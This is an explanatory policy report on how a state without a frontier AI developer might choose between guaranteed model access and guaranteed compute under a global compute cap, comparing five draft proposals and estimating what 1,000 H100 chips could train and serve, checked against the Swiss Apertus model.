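# Access to frontier models or compute to train them: choosing a guarantee under a global compute cap

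## The cap and the two guarantees

A global compute cap would be an agreement among states to limit the computing power, or "compute", used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents think the most capable models may become dangerous enough that governments will want to slow further development. The most capable general models at any time are called frontier models, and only a few companies train them. Most states that signed the agreement would have no frontier developer and would give up much of their chance of having one later. In return, they would want something, which could be an access guarantee or a compute guarantee. An access guarantee is a binding promise that they may use the models of the few developers still allowed to train them. A compute guarantee is a binding promise of computing power to train and run their own models.

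No compute cap is in force, and no state holds either guarantee. A government comparing the guarantees has to rely on draft agreements, the experience of states that depend on foreign chips and models, and similar older bargains, such as the trade in nuclear fuel.

### Training, running and adapting a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. To train the model, the developer runs a program that predicts the next word in an enormous body of text and, after each batch of predictions, adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The leading models train on tens of trillions of word fragments, over periods that can exceed 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic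 operations in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights are also easy to copy. Those of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a developer that wants to stay in control keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, and 45 were released this way, more than in any other form. The alternative that matters most to states is the open-weight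 model, whose weights anyone may download.

Each copy of a model needs little compute to run, but the total is large. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most of the world's AI compute already went into inference, because so many people use the models. Frontier developers devote a larger share of theirs to building the next model. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. A country's training costs do not depend on its population, whereas its inference costs rise with the number of users, as Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*.

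Adaptation is further training of an existing model, for instance on court records or on a language the original developer neglected. It usually takes much less compute than the original training, so a state that lacks the compute to train a frontier model may well be able to adapt one, provided it has the weights or the developer offers adaptation as a service.

### Why an agreement would limit compute

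Governments could regulate any of the things that go into AI: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is by far the easiest to govern. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever possesses a chip can also stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm can't be withheld this way, and the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA in the 1970s. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and Stanford HAI finds that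 the Taiwanese company TSMC still fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

All of this supports the claim that governments *could* enforce a limit on compute. It is less certain that training compute measures what governments are worried about. Sastry and colleagues call it a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and they note that small specialised models can be dangerous too. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a cap that had not been lowered would no longer stop anyone from training it.

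Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by having it reason longer or make many attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the literature on this and finds an emerging view that training compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own.

A state negotiating a guarantee should therefore expect the cap to change, and probably to fall. That makes "compute up to the cap" a risky phrase to accept, because the guaranteed amount would shrink each time the cap was lowered, even if better algorithms had meanwhile made each unit of compute more productive.

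### A cap on runs and a cap on chips

A model's training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. A thousand chips running for 100 days perform as many operations as 10,000 identical chips running for ten. In practice, chips fall short of their rated speed, so a careful estimate also multiplies by the fraction of that speed they reach.

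A cap on each training run limits the total operations it can use, but not how many chips a state can own. A cap on chips held limits how fast anyone can compute, but an owner could still reach a large total by running the chips for longer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), a study of how much computing past advances in algorithms had needed, also estimates total operations and hardware capacity separately before testing what various caps would have blocked.

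US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of each kind, but crossing one triggered only a duty to report. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners had to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or a little under 12 days, to reach the first. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

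The regime that Barnett describes would restrict both training runs and chip holdings. It prohibits training runs above a threshold, moves every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and allows only those centres to receive new chips. Which of these an agreement restricts matters a good deal to a state without a frontier developer. If the agreement limits only training runs, the state can buy chips freely to run models for its hospitals and schools. If it limits holdings, those chips count against the state's allowance and leave fewer for training.

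A licensed developer is an organisation that the agreement permits to train models up to the cap, or above a lower limit that binds everyone else. If, for illustration, the cap were 10²⁶ operations and the general limit 10²⁴, licensed developers could train models with a hundred times as much compute as anyone else. The idea of licensing large-scale compute is older than that of a global cap. Sastry and colleagues, five of whom worked at OpenAI, which would be an obvious candidate for a licence, record the usual objections that licensing raises barriers to competition, concentrates power and invites companies to capture their regulator. Those objections concern domestic markets, but they also apply to licensing under a global cap. With fewer licensees, a dependent state has fewer alternatives if one of them raises its prices or shuts it out.

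### Where the compute is now

Most states would have very little compute to give up under a cap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States and China also lead in notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea, though experts chose the models on its list and it is not a complete count.

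Because chips differ, figures like these are usually given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ, but it allows rough comparisons. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's range is 1.25 to 2.19 million). A state guaranteed 10,000 would have less than one per cent of that.

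### What each guarantee would promise

Governments and companies already talk about spreading the benefits of AI to countries that do not build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into sharing the resources for development, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. An access guarantee is a binding version of sharing access to finished systems, and a compute guarantee is a binding version of sharing one of the resources for development.

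**An access guarantee** is a binding promise that a state may use licensed developers' models on stated terms. The terms must define "use". It could mean as little as access to an application, such as a chatbot that civil servants open in a browser. An API gives the state more, because its own programmers can build the model into a tax helpline or a hospital's records system. Access to the weights would give it still more, and several arrangements fall between an API and the weights. The terms must also specify which models the promise covers, how soon after release the state can use them, in what quantity and at what price.

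Most countries can already buy access to the well-known chatbots. A guarantee would add an obligation to keep providing it. A state with only a commercial subscription has only a customer's rights. Abecassis and colleagues observe that a foreign model whose weights stay with the provider comes with "no guaranteed access", because the provider may restrict, degrade or end the service.

**A compute guarantee** is a binding promise of chips, or of hours on them, that a state may use to train and run its own models. A thousand chips perform the same number of operations in a year wherever they are, but the two forms differ in who controls the chips. A state possesses the chips on its own soil, whereas cloud hours, which are rented remotely in a data centre that someone else runs, leave the chips with the operator. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud compute that a provider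 can have it "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". That flexibility benefits the provider, but it is a reason for worry for a state that has moved public services onto those hours. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so renting is not a weakness in itself, but they can negotiate with several cloud providers, while a small state with one allotment may have no second supplier.

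A compute guarantee also does not include a licence to train frontier models. If the agreement sets a lower limit for unlicensed developers, a state with a large allotment of chips must still keep each training run below that limit unless its national laboratory obtains a licence. Without one, the state could use its surplus chips for inference or for many smaller models, but not to train a frontier model.

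### An invented state

Orvania is a hypothetical country with 50 million people and a national language that the leading models handle poorly. This problem is common because most of those models are optimised for English speakers. Orvania has universities and some capable engineers, but no frontier developer. Under a proposed cap, the other parties offer it a choice between API access to every licensed developer's models and a fixed quantity of chips.

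Abecassis and colleagues say that without a cap, such states face a choice between dependency, if they build their economies on American or Chinese models, and weakness, if they hold back. They propose that middle powers pool their chips and train a frontier model together, which would require a licence under a two-tier cap. Orvania's offer would still leave it with a similar choice. With access, it would depend on foreign models, though on better terms, and with chips, it might have models well behind the frontier.

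A government choosing between the two guarantees has seven questions to answer. It is better off answering them in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. **What would the compute buy?** A quantity of chips means little to a minister until someone converts it into a model of a certain quality by a certain date, and compares that model with what licensed developers already offer.
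2. **Can Orvania use what it receives?** Chips need electricity, buildings, engineers and a budget that lasts for years. Access needs offices with reliable connections, which roughly a third of the world's people lack, and staff who can build services on a model.
3. **What does the language require?** Orvania could adapt a foreign model or train a national one from the beginning. The amounts of compute differ greatly, and so may the quality.
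4. **Would the guarantee endanger others?** A promise that enables more actors to build, hold or misuse dangerous capabilities adds to proliferation. The other parties will raise this even if Orvania does not.
5. **Who can withdraw it?** The developer, the cloud operator, the chip supplier and the governments above them may each be able to stop the service, with or without a legal right to do so.
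6. **Whose rules apply?** A developer's usage policy may forbid something that Orvanian law allows, or allow something that it forbids.
7. **Who sees the data?** If the tax office sends citizens' files to a model on foreign servers, the company that operates those servers may be able to read them, and a foreign court may be able to demand them.

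## What draft agreements offer states without frontier developers

Orvania's choice between API access and a fixed quantity of chips is clearer than anything in the five main published proposals. Two are treaty texts with numbered articles, and the other three outline institutions or bargains that states would still have to draft. Proposals with the same compute cap can leave a government in very different positions, so it should also examine their other terms.

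### Two treaties with the same cap

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted fourteen articles that would bar parties from permitting any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would stay legal, but their developers and users would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. The parties would review the upper limit at least yearly, and Miotti and Wasil expect both limits to fall as algorithms improve.

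Each party must prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, and the text makes no exception for models that already exist.

The benefit clause, Article VII, is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI around the world. The clause specifies no benefit, supplier, quantity or date. A party could arguably comply by attending every meeting without agreeing to any measure. If Orvania disagreed, the two sides would consult each other under Article XII and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

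The treaty requires every party to develop and test emergency plans for stopping dangerous AI, and it lists withdrawing API access as one example. States that host developers would therefore have to prepare to cut off access, while the supply of access would be left to later talks.

The treaty has no licensed developers either. The parties would negotiate to create an international agency, which would research very powerful systems and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) also combines a global cap with a single international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks.) If such a body became the only source of new frontier models, a state like Orvania would need to know on what terms it could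 use them, and the treaty doesn't set any.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also propose banning training above 10²⁴ operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and want to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to make it safe. Their agreement would let states keep running existing models.

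DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much this matters. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Under their agreement, Orvania could keep running it on its own servers. Under Miotti and Wasil's, Orvania would probably have to forbid this. (A lawyer might contest the count, because Miotti and Wasil define an operation as a 32-bit one, and developers now mostly train with shorter numbers.)

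The MIRI draft makes adapting an existing model harder than running it. It treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training", and bans it above 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. All training above 10²² also needs approval in advance. If Orvania wanted to spend 5 × 10²² operations teaching an open-weight model its national language, it would have to report the project to the agreement's technical agency, give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, and use only approved techniques. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The agency's director could also change the limits immediately on security grounds, and the change could stand for up to thirty days before the governing council had to decide on it.

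The agency may make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The examples do not include language, so a state in Orvania's position would want it added before signing.

The ban in both treaties would also bind the United States and China, so their lead in trained models should stop growing, or at least grow much more slowly. Neither treaty lists this as a benefit. It has some value for a state with no prospect of catching up, although it gives that state nothing new to use.

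### Permission to buy chips

The main benefit of joining the MIRI agreement is that a state may keep its AI chips and buy more. Each party has 120 days to register its clusters, and must keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily produce a forbidden model.

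Sales of AI chips between parties have a "presumption of approval", while sales to outsiders have a presumption of denial. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say an incentive to join is that a member can make and possess chips "without a protective response from other states". The benefit is largely that the other parties will leave a compliant member alone.

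This falls well short of a compute guarantee. A presumption of approval helps a buyer who has the money and can find a seller, but the articles on chips do not set a price or require anyone to sell. The council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". If it did, Orvania might get a purchase approved and still lose the chips to a cloud company that offered more.

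A state could also lose the use of its chips without breaking any rule. If the technical agency decided that its methods could no longer show what certain chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off until the methods improved. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think verification is still immature. The shutdown would harm a hospital system that relied on those chips about as much as if the state had broken a rule.

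In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes chips as the reward, but he would restrict training much less. He proposes extra scrutiny for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, but no ban on training them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safety standards and check compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with those standards.

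Orvania would have to set up a certified system for regulating frontier AI, even though it has no frontier developer, and could then import the chips. Losing that permission would be a serious threat because, as Belfield points out, the chips are hard to stockpile when new generations make old ones obsolete within a few years or even months. He does not treat exclusion as permanent, since members could reassess a state that came back into compliance. He acknowledges that the arrangement could look like an unfair division between states that are allowed to hold a dangerous capability and states that are not.

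Dennis and colleagues suggest why proposals like these offer permission rather than supply. Frontier states value their own stocks of chips and, in some cases, their control over who else gets them. Buying or subsidising chips for other governments will therefore often go against their interests, whereas granting permission requires them to give up much less.

Belfield's agency would also have a mandate to promote access, for instance by helping members develop skills and computing infrastructure, but he doesn't specify an amount. He reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for France's AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Neither proposal depended on a compute cap, but a state that wants a number in its agreement could cite them.

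Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training at highly secure facilities. If costs keep rising as they have, he expects the largest training run of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars, which few states could afford alone. An ally could take part through the joint project, but a state outside the alliance would depend on how widely the partners chose to share the results.

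### Access as part of the bargain

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) come closer to an access guarantee by proposing an organisation responsible for delivering access. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership of governments and companies that develops or distributes advanced AI for societies that would otherwise miss out. They compare it to Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank.

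The Collaborative does not depend on a cap. Ho and colleagues suggest that shared access could encourage states to join a wider agreement on AI, though they call this idea speculative. They acknowledge that the systems most worth distributing may also be the easiest to misuse, so the Collaborative might have to withhold some of them, and that many recipients lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use the rest. A state that joined could take complaints to the organisation but would have no fixed entitlement.

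The most recent of the five proposals, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, ICT4Peace Foundation, July 2026), makes access a condition of the whole agreement. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

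His binding rules would apply only to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that had also shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The rules would address loss of human control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, but would not ban training at that scale outright. The lower figure is a hundred times the cap in the two treaties, so a state without a frontier developer would give up very little by accepting the rules, at least until the threshold came down.

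In return, Stauffacher proposes three forms of access:

- International support would help countries adapt open models to their own languages, legal systems and public services. He calls this "adaptation over duplication" and expects it to deliver most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.
- Groups of countries would share regional computing facilities.
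- Development banks would help fund open models that any country could use, such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose makers published its weights, training data and methods.

Open models appeal to states that worry about losing access, because a developer can't take back weights that a state has already downloaded. But the quality of these models depends on someone continuing to train and release them. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would also make it illegal to possess the stronger open models.

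Stauffacher wants the access to be "real, funded, and early". He points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose promise of peaceful technology many developing countries regard as poorly kept. He makes a good case for a guarantee, but his proposal doesn't yet contain one. It puts no figure on any of the three forms of access, and it leaves the link between obligations and benefits to negotiation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum.

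### Growth, self-determination or cooperation

The value of these offers depends on what a state hopes to achieve. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three aims: economic growth, technological self-determination, and international cooperation, which includes the strategic interests of the sharing states. The two guarantees come from their division of benefits into resources, access and money.

Sharing resources for development can mean sharing compute, data, skilled people or knowledge of training methods. It gives a country more control over its AI, helps its companies find a place in the industry, and lets its developers build models for local needs. But it is expensive, it could put dangerous tools within reach of malicious actors, and it might delay useful advances by diverting chips from the leading developers. A country may also get little use from one resource without the others, such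 as chips without engineers.

Sharing access to finished systems spares a country the cost of research and development, and it suits developers who want more customers. But the systems can be misused, and access does little for people without reliable internet connections. Leading companies may also not want to share their best systems. Price is another obstacle. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month in January 2025, cost at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. An access guarantee that didn't address price could therefore be of little use to the people it was meant for.

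Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on chips, subscriptions or something unrelated to AI. None of the five proposals offers states a defined share of AI companies' profits.

If Orvania mainly wants growth, access or money may serve it better than chips, because shared resources tend to benefit local AI developers first and everyone else later. If it wants self-determination, it has more reason to ask for resources, because access can deepen its dependence, especially if the terms forbid it from developing competing models or require it to use the provider's cloud. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that plans around a promised benefit and then loses it may end up more vulnerable.

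The states that would share benefits usually want cooperation in return. They can make the benefits conditional on safety rules, but this works best when the benefits are easy to withdraw, which is what a dependent state fears. The two sides could therefore agree on a clause while wanting opposite things from it, so Orvania's negotiators should ask early what the other parties hope to gain by sharing.

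### How the proposals compare

None of the five proposals sets a quantity of compute or model use for a state without a frontier developer. Three have no procedure for a state that doesn't receive what it expected. The other two, both treaties, have dispute procedures, but these have little to do with supply. Miotti and Wasil's procedure leads back to negotiation, and the MIRI draft's is meant "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions", which means restraining enforcement against members. The proposals are generally clearer about what happens to a recipient that breaks the rules, so the table separates failures to supply a recipient from violations by the recipient.

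| Proposal | Cap or threshold | Benefit | Who delivers it | If the recipient breaks the rules | If the benefit does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, regulation above 10²¹ | Talks on distributing the benefits of safe AI | All parties, jointly | Other parties report dangerous AI projects to the UN Security Council | Consultation and negotiation |
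| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for existing models; approval needed above 10²² | Permission to buy monitored chips and run existing models | Chip makers, if they choose to sell | Sanctions, disabled chips, or action to disrupt the project | A dispute process, but no duty to sell |
| Belfield | Extra scrutiny from 10²⁶, no ban | Permission to import advanced chips; help with skills and infrastructure | Chip-exporting states and an International AI Agency | No advanced chips until it complies | No remedy specified |
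| Ho and colleagues | None | Access to advanced AI systems | The Frontier AI Collaborative | No penalty specified | No remedy specified |
| Stauffacher | Binding rules from about 10²⁶–10²⁷, no ban | Help with adapting open models; regional compute; publicly funded open models | Development banks, donors and regional facilities | No penalty specified | No remedy specified |

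## Calculating what a share of compute would buy

Suppose Orvania's negotiators are offered the use of 1,000 H100s. The minister who must accept or reject the offer will want to know how good a model Orvania could train on these chips and how many people it could serve. A few short formulas give rough answers, which can be checked against a Swiss project.

### From chips to a model

The first formula gives the training compute that a set of chips can supply:

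> training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach, falls short of 100% mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, Orvania would have:

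> 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model it released in July 2025. This is about 160 times as much, and Orvania's chips would need 40 years to match it.

The second formula turns compute into a model:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The formula applies to a standard "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

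Orvania could use its 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. A common rule of thumb for getting the most out of training compute is 20 tokens per parameter, which would mean about 160 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens. But a larger model takes more compute each time someone uses it, so developers who expect many users often choose a smaller one and train it on more text. For Orvania, 35 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would be a plausible choice.

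### From chips to answers

Running a model skips the adjustments, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token:

> inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters, but many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network at a time. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token.

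Suppose Orvania has the weights of a model with 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. At 20% utilisation (inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training does), the 1,000 H100s would produce a million tokens a second. That is roughly 86 billion tokens a day, or 1,700 for each of Orvania's 50 million inhabitants.

In English, 1,700 tokens is around 1,300 words, enough for a few short exchanges with a chatbot. It covers much less if the model reasons at length before answering. At 5,000 tokens per answer, the chips could generate 17 million answers a day, or about one for every three inhabitants.

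The chips can't train a model and serve users at full capacity at the same time. During the 90-day training run, they could instead have produced almost 8 trillion tokens from a model somebody else had trained.

Memory limits can reduce the number of tokens considerably. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while 100 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, so the model needs at least three chips to run. A mixture-of-experts model must also keep its inactive parameters in memory. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 does not fit on eight H100s.

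Memory speed matters too. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory for each new token. In the time an H100 takes to read one two-byte parameter, it could perform about 600 operations, but each token needs only two per parameter. A server therefore has to process tokens for around 300 users at once to keep its chips fully occupied. An Orvanian ministry with a few dozen users on its own server would get far less than 20% utilisation. Demand also varies during the day, so a system sized for average demand may be too slow at ten in the morning and have idle chips at night.

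### Checking the formulas against Apertus

Apertus, the open model that Stauffacher cites as an example for development banks, is a project of the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail about the larger model to test the training formulas.

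The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion parameters times 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The team's own count, which adds up the operations in each part of the model, is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The short formula is about 7% too low, mainly because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the passage, but it is close enough for a negotiation.

Utilisation is a bigger problem. The run used 2,048 and later 4,096 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as an H100. It took about 6 million chip-hours, which works out at a utilisation of 31%, but those hours exclude failures, downtime and a slow start. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with a working system in place, a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Utilisation over that period would be about 21%.

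At 21%, Orvania's 90 days would yield 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the first estimate. Orvania's 1,000 chips would need about a year to repeat the larger Apertus run. They might be slightly faster than that, because larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips. Each Swiss chip was about 80% as productive in a cluster of 4,096 as in one of 32.

The Swiss experience also gives an idea of the other costs that the formulas omit:

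- **Failures.** A faulty driver, a bug in the operating system and slow file storage all interrupted or slowed the work. The team expected a hardware failure every few hours, so it saved the model every 250 steps to avoid losing much progress. It also tried switching the smaller model to 8-bit arithmetic, which was 26% faster. After 300 billion tokens the model's errors rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier copy. That cost 2% of the planned tokens, but a fault that nobody notices until the end can cost the whole run.
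- **Experiments.** Before the main runs, the team tested design changes on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. By the formula, each test took less than a thousandth of the compute of the 70-billion run. Together, the changes let a small model reach the same training result with 30–40% fewer tokens. The schedule left no time to test one important setting, the learning rate, at full scale, and the team suspects it set this too low for the larger model. If Orvania reserved a quarter of its chip time for tests, its final run would shrink to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but the model might well be better.
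- **Data preparation.** This takes more staff time than chip time, and it limits how much text is available. The team removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including from copies made before they opted out. This reduced one English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens. Orvania should do such work before its allotment begins, or it will use up chip-hours while it waits for the data.

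The Swiss team received the computing time for Apertus as a grant, so a state without a national supercomputer has to estimate what the same run would cost it. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 8.8 million chip-hours would cost about $18 million. Buying chips costs more upfront. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, Orvania's 1,000 would cost about $31 million, and 4,096 would cost $128 million. The Swiss team estimates that the run would use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost about $500,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. None of these figures covers salaries, and the purchase prices exclude the building and the network.

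Frontier developers spend far more. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. If the agreement guaranteed Orvania the same 1,000 chips throughout, its allotment would be much smaller relative to the frontier by 2028.

### How good Apertus is

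Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with other open models. The most useful comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters and trained on about as many tokens, so the two models took similar amounts of compute. Apertus scored 70% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Llama scored 88%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Apertus scored 31% and Llama scored 60%. The Swiss team points out that most of the other models had received additional reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding, and Apertus had not yet. The restrictions on Apertus's training data may also have lowered its scores.

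Apertus did better in an area of special interest to the project, beating Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. This is encouraging for Orvania, although Llama still led on the tests of cultural knowledge, including one about Switzerland.

The gap to the frontier was much larger. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing gets 25%, the larger Apertus model scored 31%. A month before Apertus was released, OpenAI reported over 85% for GPT-5 on the hardest subset of those questions. Grok 4, also released that summer, used about 74 times as much training compute as Apertus.

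Version 1.5 followed in July 2026, and the model can now work with images and audio and reason in several steps, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Its developers, the Swiss AI Initiative, describe it on their website, *Apertus*, as competitive with the best open models of its size, which is a narrower claim than being competitive with the frontier. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads and several practical uses, but finds that weaknesses on key tasks still hold the model back.

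The team is training version 2.0 for release in 2027. According to Blick, project co-lead Imanol Schlag told a conference in Zurich that it would be the largest model the team could train on its own infrastructure, the Alps supercomputer. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips. At the 21% utilisation calculated above, the whole machine would need about seven years to match the training compute of Grok 4. A wealthy country with excellent universities and one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers can produce a useful national model this way, but probably not a frontier one.

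### Why the height of the cap matters

The same arithmetic shows how long Orvania would take to reach various levels of training compute. The second column assumes that Orvania uses all 1,000 chips at the original 40% utilisation, and the third assumes that it uses them all at the Swiss rate.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 40% | Time at 21% | H100s needed to finish in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
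| 10²⁴, the cap in both treaties | 29 days | 55 days | 320 |
| 6.7 × 10²⁴, Apertus 70B | 195 days | 1 year | 2,200 |
| 10²⁶, Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny | 8 years | 15 years | 32,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶, Grok 4 | 40 years | 75 years | 160,000 |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, Orvania could reach the limit within two months, and a company with a million chips could go no higher. This would close the gap in training compute between their new models. Orvania would have to give up the 3 × 10²⁴ run in the first example. The larger Apertus model would be at almost seven times the limit, but the smaller one, at about 7 × 10²³ operations, would still be legal. The smaller model took roughly a ninth of the larger one's compute and averaged 59% on tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 63% for the larger one.

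Equal compute would not make the models equally good, as the comparison with Llama shows. The company could still pay for better data, run hundreds of experiments for every one of Orvania's, and train many models below the limit before choosing the best. A low cap narrows the gap by holding the leaders back and does not improve Orvania's own model.

A new Orvanian model would also have to compete with existing models, which the MIRI draft lets states keep using. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the draft's cap. A model trained below the cap would be at a disadvantage against such models, at least until better algorithms allowed it to catch up.

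Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, licensed developers could train another Grok 4. Orvania would need 160,000 H100s to do so in 90 days, and at the price above, the chips alone would cost about $5 billion. Stauffacher argues that no low- or middle-income country can afford a frontier run by itself, and that regional facilities would change that. They would help, but perhaps not enough. If Orvania and nine neighbours each contributed 1,000 chips, they could perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about a sixteenth of Grok 4's training compute.

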